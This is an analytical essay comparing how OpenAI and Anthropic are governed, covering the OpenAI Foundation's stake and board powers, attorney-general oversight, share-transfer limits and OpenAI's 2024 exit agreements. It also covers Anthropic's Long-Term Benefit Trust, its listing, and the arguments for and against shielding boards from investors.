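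These percentages are now out of date, but no full breakdown has replaced them. Microsoft still held approximately 27% on 31 March 2026, according to *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), an analysis of Microsoft's quarterly report. New shares dilute existing holders, so the Foundation probably owns less than 26% today. The current round alone would make little difference, since selling $20 billion of new shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking would reduce a 26% stake to about 25.6%. The Foundation's stake has still risen in dollar value, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September.

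Dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right comes with its Class N stock and does not depend on the size of its financial stake. But dilution does make it easier for other investors to remove a director the Foundation supports. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, they would need about 83% of their own votes to do so, down from 90%.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI would then be worth over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better, and that it could bias the safety committee. The warrant does create this incentive, though the Foundation's 26% stake already creates a similar one. Anthropic's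 trustees hold no equity, so they don't have this conflict.

### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general cannot appoint a director or block a model themselves. They can demand information, and they can go to court.

California's agreement entitles its attorney general to meet members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from the business every quarter. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

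- a change of control of the business;
- a change to its mission;
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its Class N stock in some other way;
- moving either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general receives notice of a proposed change and can hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense. But if the Foundation insisted on going ahead, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

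An attorney general's chance of winning would depend on what OpenAI had done. If the business released a model that the safety committee had ordered it to hold back, that would plainly breach the agreement with California, and the attorney general could take the case to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the agreement names for disputes. If the committee itself approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorney general would have to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could intervene in such a case "in principle". This case would be much harder to prove, because the court would have to judge the directors' reasons as well as their actions.

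The agreement sets no fines or automatic penalties. But Bonta reserved all his legal rights and made his decision not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If that information turned out to be false, he would have grounds to reopen the matter.

The attorneys general also asked for more disclosure than PBC law requires. OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. As of September 2026, shortly before the first report was due, it had not published one. In its review that month, Not For Private Gain rated three commitments as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in decisions about safety, the duty to supply the Foundation with resources, and the promise of a mostly independent board. It did not claim that any of them had definitely been broken, and much of the evidence needed to tell is private.

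The terms have no end date, but OpenAI and the California attorney general can end their agreement if both consent in writing. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the terms. The strength of this safeguard therefore depends on who the two attorneys general are and how much they are willing to spend fighting one of the largest companies in their states.

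### How far the two boards overlap

At the restructuring, the boards of the Foundation and the business were "virtually identical", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Kolter attends that board's meetings as a non-voting observer and receives all the information its directors regularly receive, plus any other information they are given on safety and security.

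In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, had joined both its board and that of the business. In September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the safety committee. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the business's board.

| | Foundation board | OpenAI Group board |
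|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Directors | Directors |
| Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Directors | Observers without a vote |
| Total directors | 11 | 9 |

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

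The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year from the restructuring to have a second director who did not sit on the board of the business, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that deadline. It clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. On that reading, one of the original directors should have left the board of the business. The difference matters because appointing a newcomer left all the existing overlap between the two boards in place.

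Kolter and Christiano, two of the Foundation's eleven directors, could decide a close dispute. Suppose that four of the nine directors of the business wanted to replace Altman and five did not. The four would lose a vote on that board, but with Kolter and Christiano they would have six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, the six could replace directors of the business until its board agreed with them. Kolter and Christiano could not do this without support from at least four of the directors who serve on both boards.

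OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and this argument has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards know the business well, and two boards with different members could obstruct each other. But the overlap also means the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves. They owe one set of duties to the public and another to a company with investors, and must attend a yearly training session on keeping the two separate. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

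Most directors of the business must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The business's board decides who qualifies. Altman is its only member from management, but according to Not For Private Gain, Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

### How OpenAI compares with Anthropic

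At both companies, the people charged with protecting the mission choose their own colleagues and successors. Those at OpenAI have more formal power because they appoint the company's whole board and can halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees can do neither. But Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company they oversee. OpenAI's rules do not bar its chief executive from sitting on the board that appoints his supervisors.

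| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseers? | The trustees choose fellow trustees, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board | The Foundation's directors choose fellow directors; Altman is one of them |
| Who can dismiss them? | The trustees can decline to renew one another's one-year terms; the founders and employees together can overrule the trust | No investor; the Foundation's board controls its own membership |
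| Can a public official step in? | No attorney general has a comparable agreement; securities regulators police what the company tells investors | The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue to enforce the mission and the 2025 terms |

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter called OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated" from investors and Anthropic's only partly insulated. Since Anthropic's listing, outside investors have been unable to remove the guardians at either company. Only OpenAI's guardians answer to a public official for how they pursue the mission.

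## Limits on selling shares

OpenAI's shareholders cannot sell without the company's consent, and neither could Anthropic's until it listed. These limits let a company decide who its shareholders are and when employees, who often receive much of their pay in shares, can sell those shares.

### How the limits work

Most startups require board approval before anyone sells common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). The company often also has a right of first refusal. If an engineer agrees to sell shares to an outside fund for $1 million, for example, the company can buy them at that price instead, so it can keep out a buyer it dislikes if it is willing to pay. Limits on preferred stock, which venture investors usually hold, vary more, but they become much more common once a company is worth over $10 billion.

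Another clause usually voids any unapproved sale. If the engineer sold to the fund without approval, the company would still treat the engineer as the shareholder. The fund would have no vote and no claim on the company, and would have to try to recover its money from the engineer.

Under Delaware law, if a company adds a restriction on selling shares after someone has acquired them, it binds that person only if they accept it. Whether a sale is void can therefore depend on when the seller got the shares and what the seller signed, which are hard for an outside buyer to check.

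Because holders cannot sell freely, large private companies organize sales rounds, also called tender offers. The company finds the buyers, agrees on a price with them, and decides who may sell and how much. OpenAI held three rounds between 2021 and March 2024, and later ones were much larger. In December 2024 it arranged for about 400 current and former employees to sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share, as Goldman (2024) reported. In October 2025 about 600 people sold, and roughly 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Employees had to hold their stock for two years before selling it.

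### Warnings against unapproved sales

Investors who could not buy shares from either company looked for ways around the limits. One was to buy a stake in a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists to hold a single investment. The SPV, rather than its investors, appears on the AI company's list of shareholders. Another was a forward contract, in which a shareholder takes money now and promises to hand over shares later.

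OpenAI (2025) warned against both in July 2025, and against digital tokens said to represent its equity. Its rule requires written consent even for indirect transfers and for pledging shares as security for a loan. It said a breach could lead to "the invalidation of the underlying equity", so a shareholder who sells without consent may lose the shares as well as the sale. OpenAI promised to enforce the rule vigorously.

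Anthropic (2026) first published a notice on share transfers in February 2026. Under its bylaws, any transfer of common or preferred stock needed the board's approval, and special purpose vehicles (SPVs) could not acquire the stock at all. By May the notice listed eight firms that Anthropic said had no authority to trade its shares: Open Door Partners, Unicorns Exchange, Pachamama, Lionheart Ventures, Hiive, Forge Global, Sydecar and Upmarket.

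Several of the firms objected, Quartz (2026) reported. Forge and Hiive said they handled only transfers that the company had approved. Sydecar called its role administrative and said its clients had to confirm that they had the necessary consents. Anthropic later removed every firm from the list except Unicorns Exchange, which had described itself as a matchmaking service. Anthropic cautioned that removing a firm did not mean approving its investments. Its original warning also said that anyone selling its shares to the general public was probably either committing fraud or offering something that might be worthless, but the later version does not mention fraud.

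Axios expected little enforcement, because a legal fight with so many holders could have delayed Anthropic's listing. Some SPVs that claimed to own Anthropic stock had filed papers with the SEC. Private contracts with approved shareholders are even harder to stop, because they can pass on the shares' gains and losses without changing who owns them on the company's books.

### What a hostile buyer could do

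Neither company mentions its mission in these notices. Anthropic says its aim is to protect people from invalid transfers and fraud. A defender of the limits could still argue that they keep out buyers who would push a safety-minded company toward profit, but that argument depends on what such buyers could do with the shares.

Even a rival that bought Microsoft's whole stake in OpenAI, for hundreds of billions of dollars, would be no closer to controlling the board than Microsoft is. It could at most help to remove a director, whom the Foundation would then replace.

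At Anthropic, the founders would outvote even someone who bought every other Class A share. The company had about 7.73 billion of these shares after its offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the founders own about 1.66 billion of them. Together with the Class F share, that gives them about 61% of the general vote. (Anthropic's valuation implied 57%, probably because it also counts shares that the company has yet to issue, such as those behind employees' stock options.)

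The limits affected control more before the listing, because they let Anthropic choose who could vote on the investor override. But a hostile buyer would have needed nearly every other voter to agree. The company's leaders could just as easily have used the consent rule to keep out investors who sided with the trustees against them. A consent rule can protect an ordinary private company with one vote per share from a takeover, but it adds little where other rules already determine who elects the board.

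### What the limits do secure

The best practical reason for the limits is control over information. Delaware shareholders can demand to see some of a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. People who take part in a sales round may learn much more. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes an internal document in which OpenAI said the law required it to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same round. In earlier rounds, that information would have been useful to a rival because it included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft, some still under negotiation.

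The limits also affect who can sue. Without OpenAI's consent, nobody can assemble the 2% stake needed to challenge how its directors balance profit against the public benefit. Other suits, for example over directors who enriched themselves, require no minimum stake, but the plaintiff normally has to be a shareholder. By restricting who can become a shareholder, the limits protect the company from well-founded suits as well as nuisance suits.

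Companies also limit sales to comply with securities law. Shares that a company has sold privately are "restricted securities", which holders can sell to the public only after registering them or under an exemption, as the law firm Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale* explains. By approving each sale, a company can check that an exemption applies and keep the number of shareholders below the level that would require it to start reporting publicly. OpenAI warns that a buyer or seller who breaks these laws may be liable and that the sale may be reversed.

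Finally, the limits help a company keep its share price orderly. In May 2026, prices on trading platforms implied that Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion, while its latest completed funding round had valued it at $380 billion. Unicorns Exchange told Quartz that it had received more than 50 inquiries in about 90 days, from buyers who together wanted over $1 trillion of stock. That is more than the platforms implied the whole company was worth, so neither the demand nor the price looks reliable. According to Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares*, everyone in a company-run round sells at one price, usually close to the price in the latest funding round.

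Keeping share prices orderly can cost employees a lot of money. If Anthropic had held a round at the $380 billion valuation that May, sellers would have received 38% of their shares' implied value on the platforms. They could not have accepted a better offer elsewhere without the board's approval.

All of these are ordinary business reasons, and they would apply equally to a private company with no mission beyond profit.

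### OpenAI's exit agreements

The strongest evidence that such limits can serve leaders comes from OpenAI. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 17 May 2024) reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many were worth millions of dollars.

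Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign and said he had given up a large sum by refusing. OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign.

Vox published many of the documents on 22 May. In two cases former employees had seven days to sign. When one of them asked for another two weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee hired a lawyer and refused the first agreement, OpenAI changed the threat. If he did not sign, he could keep his equity but could not take part in future sales rounds.

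This second threat worked only because of the transfer limits. If OpenAI's shares had traded freely, a former employee excluded from a round could have sold to someone else. Under the consent rule, he would have owned shares that were worth a lot on paper but that he couldn't sell, perhaps for years. OpenAI could therefore put heavy pressure on a critic without canceling any shares.

Altman apologized, saying he had not known about the provision on canceling equity. But in April 2023 he had signed the founding documents of the company that held employees' equity. Those documents gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' equity and complete discretion over who could sell in its share-sale rounds. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

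Some of OpenAI's restrictions were normal. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over repurchasing their equity. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to cancel vested equity was "egregious and unusual." No case has come to light in which OpenAI carried out the threat, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. It was aimed at people who knew how the company handled safety and no longer depended on it for a salary.

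### The reversal and the rules since

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also removed the ban on criticism from the standard papers and released most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The ban still applied to those whose agreements also barred the company from criticizing them.

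The following month it changed the rules for its sales rounds, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| | Earlier rounds | Rules from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per seller | In at least two rounds, $10 million for current employees and $2 million for former ones | The same for both |
| Former employees at competitors | Could sell only outside the official round, to OpenAI or investors it had approved | Can join the official round |
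| Order of sale | Former employees usually sold months after current ones | Current employees go first if there are too many sellers |
| Forced sale to the company | Allowed at any time, at "fair market value" | OpenAI says it will not enforce such clauses |

People had feared that OpenAI could use the forced-sale clause to buy employees out for nothing, based on the $0 fair market value that employees had declared to the tax authorities when they received their equity. OpenAI said it had never done so.

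OpenAI had said it excluded competitors' employees from official rounds to protect sensitive information. It later found that it could admit them, which suggests the exclusion was less necessary than it had claimed. Former employees took part in the December 2024 sale, so OpenAI kept its promise to include them at least that time. It later let former employees donate shares to charity, an option it had expected to offer only to current staff, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

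But these are company policies. OpenAI still decides whether to hold a round, and its shareholders still need its consent to sell anywhere else. That gives leaders some influence over employees even if they never threaten anyone. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, employees were waiting for a sale that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reports that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. Anyone hoping to sell therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back.

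### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic no longer chooses who buys its Class A shares, so a rival, a critic or a hostile fund can buy them on Nasdaq. Most existing holders cannot sell yet because they are under lock-ups, which are temporary agreements meant to keep too many shares from being sold just after a listing. Lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that the company has not yet issued.

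The lock-ups end in stages. On the first day of trading, up to 315 million shares became available to employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. These holders could sell at most 10% of what they held between them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch gives the later dates from the final prospectus:

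| Date | Further shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |

The rest follow over the next year. A lock-up gives leaders much less power over individuals than a consent rule does, because it expires on a public schedule. Anthropic put current and former employees in the same group for the early release. Once the lock-ups end, a former employee who criticizes the company can sell Class A shares on the market like anyone else.

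The trust and the Founder LLC kept their special shares, and about 5.64 billion non-voting Class N shares remain. If unaffiliated buyers acquired all the Class N shares and they became Class A, the founders' portion of the general vote would fall only from about 61% to 56%. Anthropic gave up its power to choose who owns its Class A shares but kept control of its board, so that control evidently did not depend on choosing the shareholders.

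## The case that controlled ownership protects the mission

The serious defense of controlled ownership is about who picks the directors, not who may own shares. Anthropic and its lawyers set out most of this defense in 2023.

### Why investors should not choose the board

Anthropic's founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that the laws and customs that restrain other dangerous industries did not yet restrain AI companies. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the trust, gave this account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. If regulators can't yet stop an AI company from doing harm, preventing that harm depends heavily on the company's directors.

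Anthropic described the problem in terms of externalities, which are a transaction's costs or benefits to people who did not agree to it. A customer who dislikes an AI system's price or terms can bargain or go elsewhere, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out by a customer using the system has no contract with the company and therefore no way to charge it for the risk. Anthropic thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before, and might include threats to all of humanity.

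Safety will therefore sometimes cost shareholders money. Anthropic said that public benefit and profit do not conflict in most daily decisions, and that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in those. It built the trust for extreme cases, such as a choice between being first to release a model and taking the time to check it for catastrophic risks.

Directors who spend shareholders' money on safety have to worry about keeping their seats. Anthropic pointed out that in an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. PBC status reduces the risk of a lawsuit, but shareholders can still vote the directors out without giving a reason.

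Anthropic concluded that someone without a financial stake should choose most of its directors. It called the trust "a different kind of stockholder", because directors would want to satisfy the trustees much as directors elsewhere want to satisfy investors. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic quoted the trust's chair, Buddy Shah, as saying that Fontaine would "help guide Anthropic" through the challenges of increasingly powerful AI. That sounds more like advice than a threat to replace directors, though the trustees can do both.

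### The attorneys general's reasons

The attorneys general of Delaware and California also wanted people other than investors to choose OpenAI's directors, but for a different reason. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings wanted to keep the nonprofit in control, to have it treated fairly in the restructuring, and to stop the business's financial interests from diluting the safety mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that lawyers for the two states argued that OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring and that the Foundation needed a way to keep control alongside powerful new investors.

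This argument comes from charity law. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries. OpenAI had committed itself to serving the public before it took investors' money, so investors could buy a share of the profits but not the right to change its purpose.

That is a firmer legal basis than Anthropic's, because it does not depend on a prediction about how investors would vote. But it applies only to companies that began as charities, and Anthropic did not.

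### A release delayed by three months

Suppose a board delays a new model by three months because the safety team has found a problem, and the company loses $5 billion in revenue. That sum is realistic for Anthropic and equals about one quarter's revenue growth. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts it at $16.8 billion in the third.

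Anthropic could afford that, since it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz. But its shareholders could lose much more than $5 billion, because the share price depends on how fast investors expect the company to grow. When Anthropic reported slower third-quarter growth, prediction markets' estimate of its value fell by about 4%. A 4% fall from its $1.75 trillion value after the first day of trading would cost shareholders $70 billion.

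The table shows who could punish the board under three structures. It assumes that each company is a PBC and that the dual-class company's founder owns a tenth of the shares but has most of the votes.

| | One vote per share | Dual-class structure | Trust elects most directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the directors who chose the delay? | The shareholders | The founder | The trustees |
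| What do those people lose if the company's value falls by $70 billion? | $70 billion | $7 billion | Nothing |
| Can a bidder buy control and release the model? | Yes, if enough shareholders sell | Only with the founder's agreement | Not while the trust keeps its majority |
| Can unhappy shareholders sell or sue? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With one vote per share, an investment fund could buy a small stake, nominate its own candidates for the board and ask other shareholders to support them. If those candidates won a majority of seats, they could appoint a chief executive who would release the delayed model immediately. A three-month delay would often be over before the annual meeting, so the vote would matter mainly as a threat. Directors who expect to lose their seats may decide not to delay the model at all.

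In the dual-class company, a founder who supports the delay can keep the directors in office, and one who opposes it can remove them, even if every other shareholder disagrees.

The trustees can also keep the directors in office, no matter how far the share price falls. If the directors had refused to delay the model, the trustees could have replaced them with people who would delay it. Under the other two structures, nobody without a financial stake has that power.

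People can still punish the company without a vote. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the main threat to an AI company's mission may come from "superstakeholders", such as employees and business partners with a large interest in its future profits. After a $70 billion fall, researchers who are paid in shares might leave, and suppliers of computing power might demand better terms. Hobart similarly argues that even Robert Pera, who owns 93% of the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, has complete control only in a legal sense, because it is hard to make the people in a company do what they don't want to do.

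### What the founders' votes add

A separate argument for giving founders extra votes is that the votes protect the company from takeovers, large strategic investors and pressure for quarterly results.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that a takeover can defeat a company's social aims even when most shareholders support them. Suppose a bidder offers 30% above the market price for a careful company and plans to raise profits by making it less careful. Someone who owns 100 of its billion shares may dislike the plan but takes the money, knowing that 100 shares will not decide the outcome. If enough shareholders do the same, the bidder wins. A board that expects this may abandon the social aims itself, so that no bidder can promise higher profits by abandoning them. Hart and Zingales suggest dual-class shares or boards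 like those of charitable foundations as remedies.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's offer to buy the company even if they distrusted him, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought it was worth. A PBC's directors could lawfully refuse such an offer, but if the company had one vote per share, the shareholders could then replace them with directors who would accept.

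At Anthropic, the trust already prevents a bidder from taking control of the board, because a bidder could elect only three of the seven directors even without the founders' special share. The founders' votes aren't needed against Amazon and Google either, because neither company has a general vote.

According to The Next Web, supporters of founder control say it lets leaders plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, that fit this view. Technology companies that listed with a dual-class structure since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed them by 2.4 points.

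These figures suggest that founder control has not generally hurt investors. They don't show that it caused the better returns, since founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on extra votes. They also don't measure whether founders used their freedom for anything other than profit.

As long as the founders and trustees agree, the founders' votes protect the trust from investors, who can no longer form a majority to end it without the Founder LLC. This is the main way those votes help the mission.

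If the founders and the trust disagree, the founders can use the same votes, together with the employees', to overrule the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust could make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate models carefully, so it was meant to check managers as well as investors. The founders' power to overrule the trust is hard to reconcile with that purpose. The founders also have a lot of money at stake. A 4% fall in the share price from its first-day close would cost each of them about $930 million, or about $190 million after the pledged gifts.

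A defender could reply that the founders know more about AI safety than most of the current trustees, and might need to stop the trustees from making a bad mistake. That is a good reason to give the founders some board seats, but a weaker reason to let them overrule the trustees, because the case for the trust was that people with money at stake should not make the final decisions.

### If rivals show no restraint

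Fried and Reiter doubt that mission guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because other companies will rush to take the profitable opportunities that the careful ones give up. If customers spent the $5 billion on a rival's equally dangerous model, the public would gain nothing from the delay. The careful company would have less money and influence, and its engineers might leave to build the same product elsewhere.

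Anthropic says it can start a "race to the top", in which rivals come under pressure to match its safety practices, but only if it is technically and commercially viable. This reasonably explains why a safety-minded company would compete at all. But it also gives directors an argument against almost any delay, because every delay weakens the commercial position that the company's influence depends on. Directors who took this argument far enough would behave much like directors elected by investors.

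A better reply is that some dangers are specific to one company's model. If the safety team has found that spies could steal the model, or that its safeguards are easy to break, fixing the problem before release prevents harm whatever other companies do. Delay helps less when the danger comes from an ability that every leading model will soon have. If a rival is going to release an equally capable model in a month, a three-month delay gives the public only about one month of extra safety. Protection from investors is therefore worth much more when the danger is specific to the company.

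Dangers shared across the industry call for rules that bind every company. Directors who don't answer to investors are freer to support such rules when they would cost their company money, but they can't make other companies follow them. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October filing that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not slow development unless they slow down too. Without common rules, competition could lead companies to cut back on safety. According to ABC News, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their safeguards as they face more competition from Chinese models.

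Competition also makes both companies depend on investors for money, whoever elects their boards. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes a May 2025 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers defended its restructuring, and concludes that OpenAI was especially afraid of anything that would slow its fundraising. Anthropic has more than enough cash for one delay, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Several long delays would be much harder to pay for while its rivals kept growing.

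### Protection for bad judgment

If investors can't punish a board for delaying a dangerous model, they also can't punish it for delaying a harmless one or releasing a dangerous one. Fried and Reiter argue that a company can't solve this by rewarding guardians for good decisions, because benefit to society is too open-ended to be measured as profit can be. Guardians with no financial stake have one less reason to favor profit, but they may still lack judgment or courage. They may do too little and give way to founders, employees and business partners, or do so much that they harm both the investors and the mission.

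One reply is that investors are a poor check on the worst mistakes. Delays lose them money, so they have good reason to punish unnecessary ones, but they have less reason to punish a reckless release if other people suffer most of the harm. Taking away their votes therefore mainly removes a check on too much caution. This argument is fairly convincing for harm that falls on outsiders, but less so for an accident that would also bring lawsuits or drive customers away, since investors would want to prevent that too. And even if investors would not stop a reckless release, trustees might not either.

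The trust's designers took the risk of bad judgment by trustees seriously. They called the trust an experiment, gave trustees one-year terms so that their colleagues would regularly reassess them, and included the investor override. Fried and Reiter thought investors would probably use the override in the right cases. In their view, a large majority of investors would be unlikely to dismiss trustees who were protecting humanity from a real danger, and even investors who wanted to might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Investors would be more likely to act against trustees widely seen as unreasonable.

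This reply was good before the listing, but it is weaker now that the power to overrule the trustees has passed to insiders. If the trustees tried to stop a release the founders had approved, the founders would be judging a dispute about their own decision.

OpenAI's directors still answer to two outsiders, the attorneys general. *Not For Private Gain* quotes Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But the attorneys general's role is to enforce the mission, so they mainly check directors who neglect it. Directors who held back a harmless model for too long could say they were putting safety first, as the attorneys general had asked them to.

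## The case that it entrenches leaders

Fried and Reiter describe mission guardians as "agents without principals", people who act for others but answer only to themselves. Some AI safety writers worry instead that Anthropic's trustees may depend too much on the leaders they oversee. Large investors and many corporate law scholars object mainly to founders having more votes than their shares justify. These critics agree that the leaders are too hard to remove, but the investors want more votes for shareholders, while the safety writers want stronger trustees.

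### Overseers who depend on the leaders

Anthropic chose its first five trustees. Fried and Reiter list them as Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures, Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Buddy Shah, the only one still serving. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei has therefore had a say in who becomes a trustee, and the trustees elect most of the directors who supervise him.

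Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, but it could easily do both. Founders who care about safety will probably pick trustees who care about it too, but they are unlikely to pick people who might want to dismiss them.

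Trustees may also hope to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing public suggests that he went easy on Anthropic during his seven months or so as a trustee, but his move shows that a trustee with no equity can still have a career interest in staying on good terms with the leadership.

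Overseers also rely on managers for information. Shah and Richard Fontaine each run another organization, and neither can test a new model for dangerous abilities himself. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but according to KSL, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They can question the safety team, but they have to know what to ask. AI safety also seems thinly represented among the trustees, though Kingston noted that Ben Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of losing control of AI.

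OpenAI's experience suggests this worry is realistic. According to Gioino, former directors have testified that Sam Altman misled them. A board that gets its facts from the chief executive may not learn that it has reason to dismiss him.

Gioino also writes that Altman selected OpenAI's current board, but at least one director, Adam D'Angelo, was already on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. The nine people who sit on the boards of both the business and the Foundation have another reason to avoid a fight with management. Fried and Reiter point out that some of the value the business creates goes to the Foundation, where these directors can give it to causes they favor. If they slow the business down, they will have less to give away.

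Defenders can reply that choosing someone is different from controlling them. Judges can rule against the president who appointed them because the president can't remove them. Anthropic's founders likewise can't remove a trustee on their own, and the trustees can replace four directors without asking the founders. Anthropic calls the trustees independent of management and investors. At OpenAI, two Foundation directors have no vote on the board of the business, and the attorneys general can demand information that managers might prefer to withhold.

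This is a good reply, but it fits Anthropic less well than judges. American federal judges serve for life, while trustees need their colleagues' votes every year, and the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust's majority also helps only with decisions that reach the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to let the directors decide whether to release a dangerous model. If there is none, the trustees might learn of a bad decision only after the release.

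There is also little evidence of how the trustees behave in a dispute. In 2024, Stein-Perlman complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Some of the agreements behind the trust were still private then. The October filing resolved much of this complaint for outside investors, but a similar doubt now applies to the founders.

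### The objection to permanent founder votes

Pension funds and other large investors have opposed shares with unequal voting rights for years. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, says a cornerstone of capitalism is that shareholders have a say in proportion to what they own. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Voting on Voting Rights* (2025) lists several groups that have campaigned against dual-class shares, including the Council of Institutional Investors in the United States, the International Corporate Governance Network, and associations in Australia and Asia.

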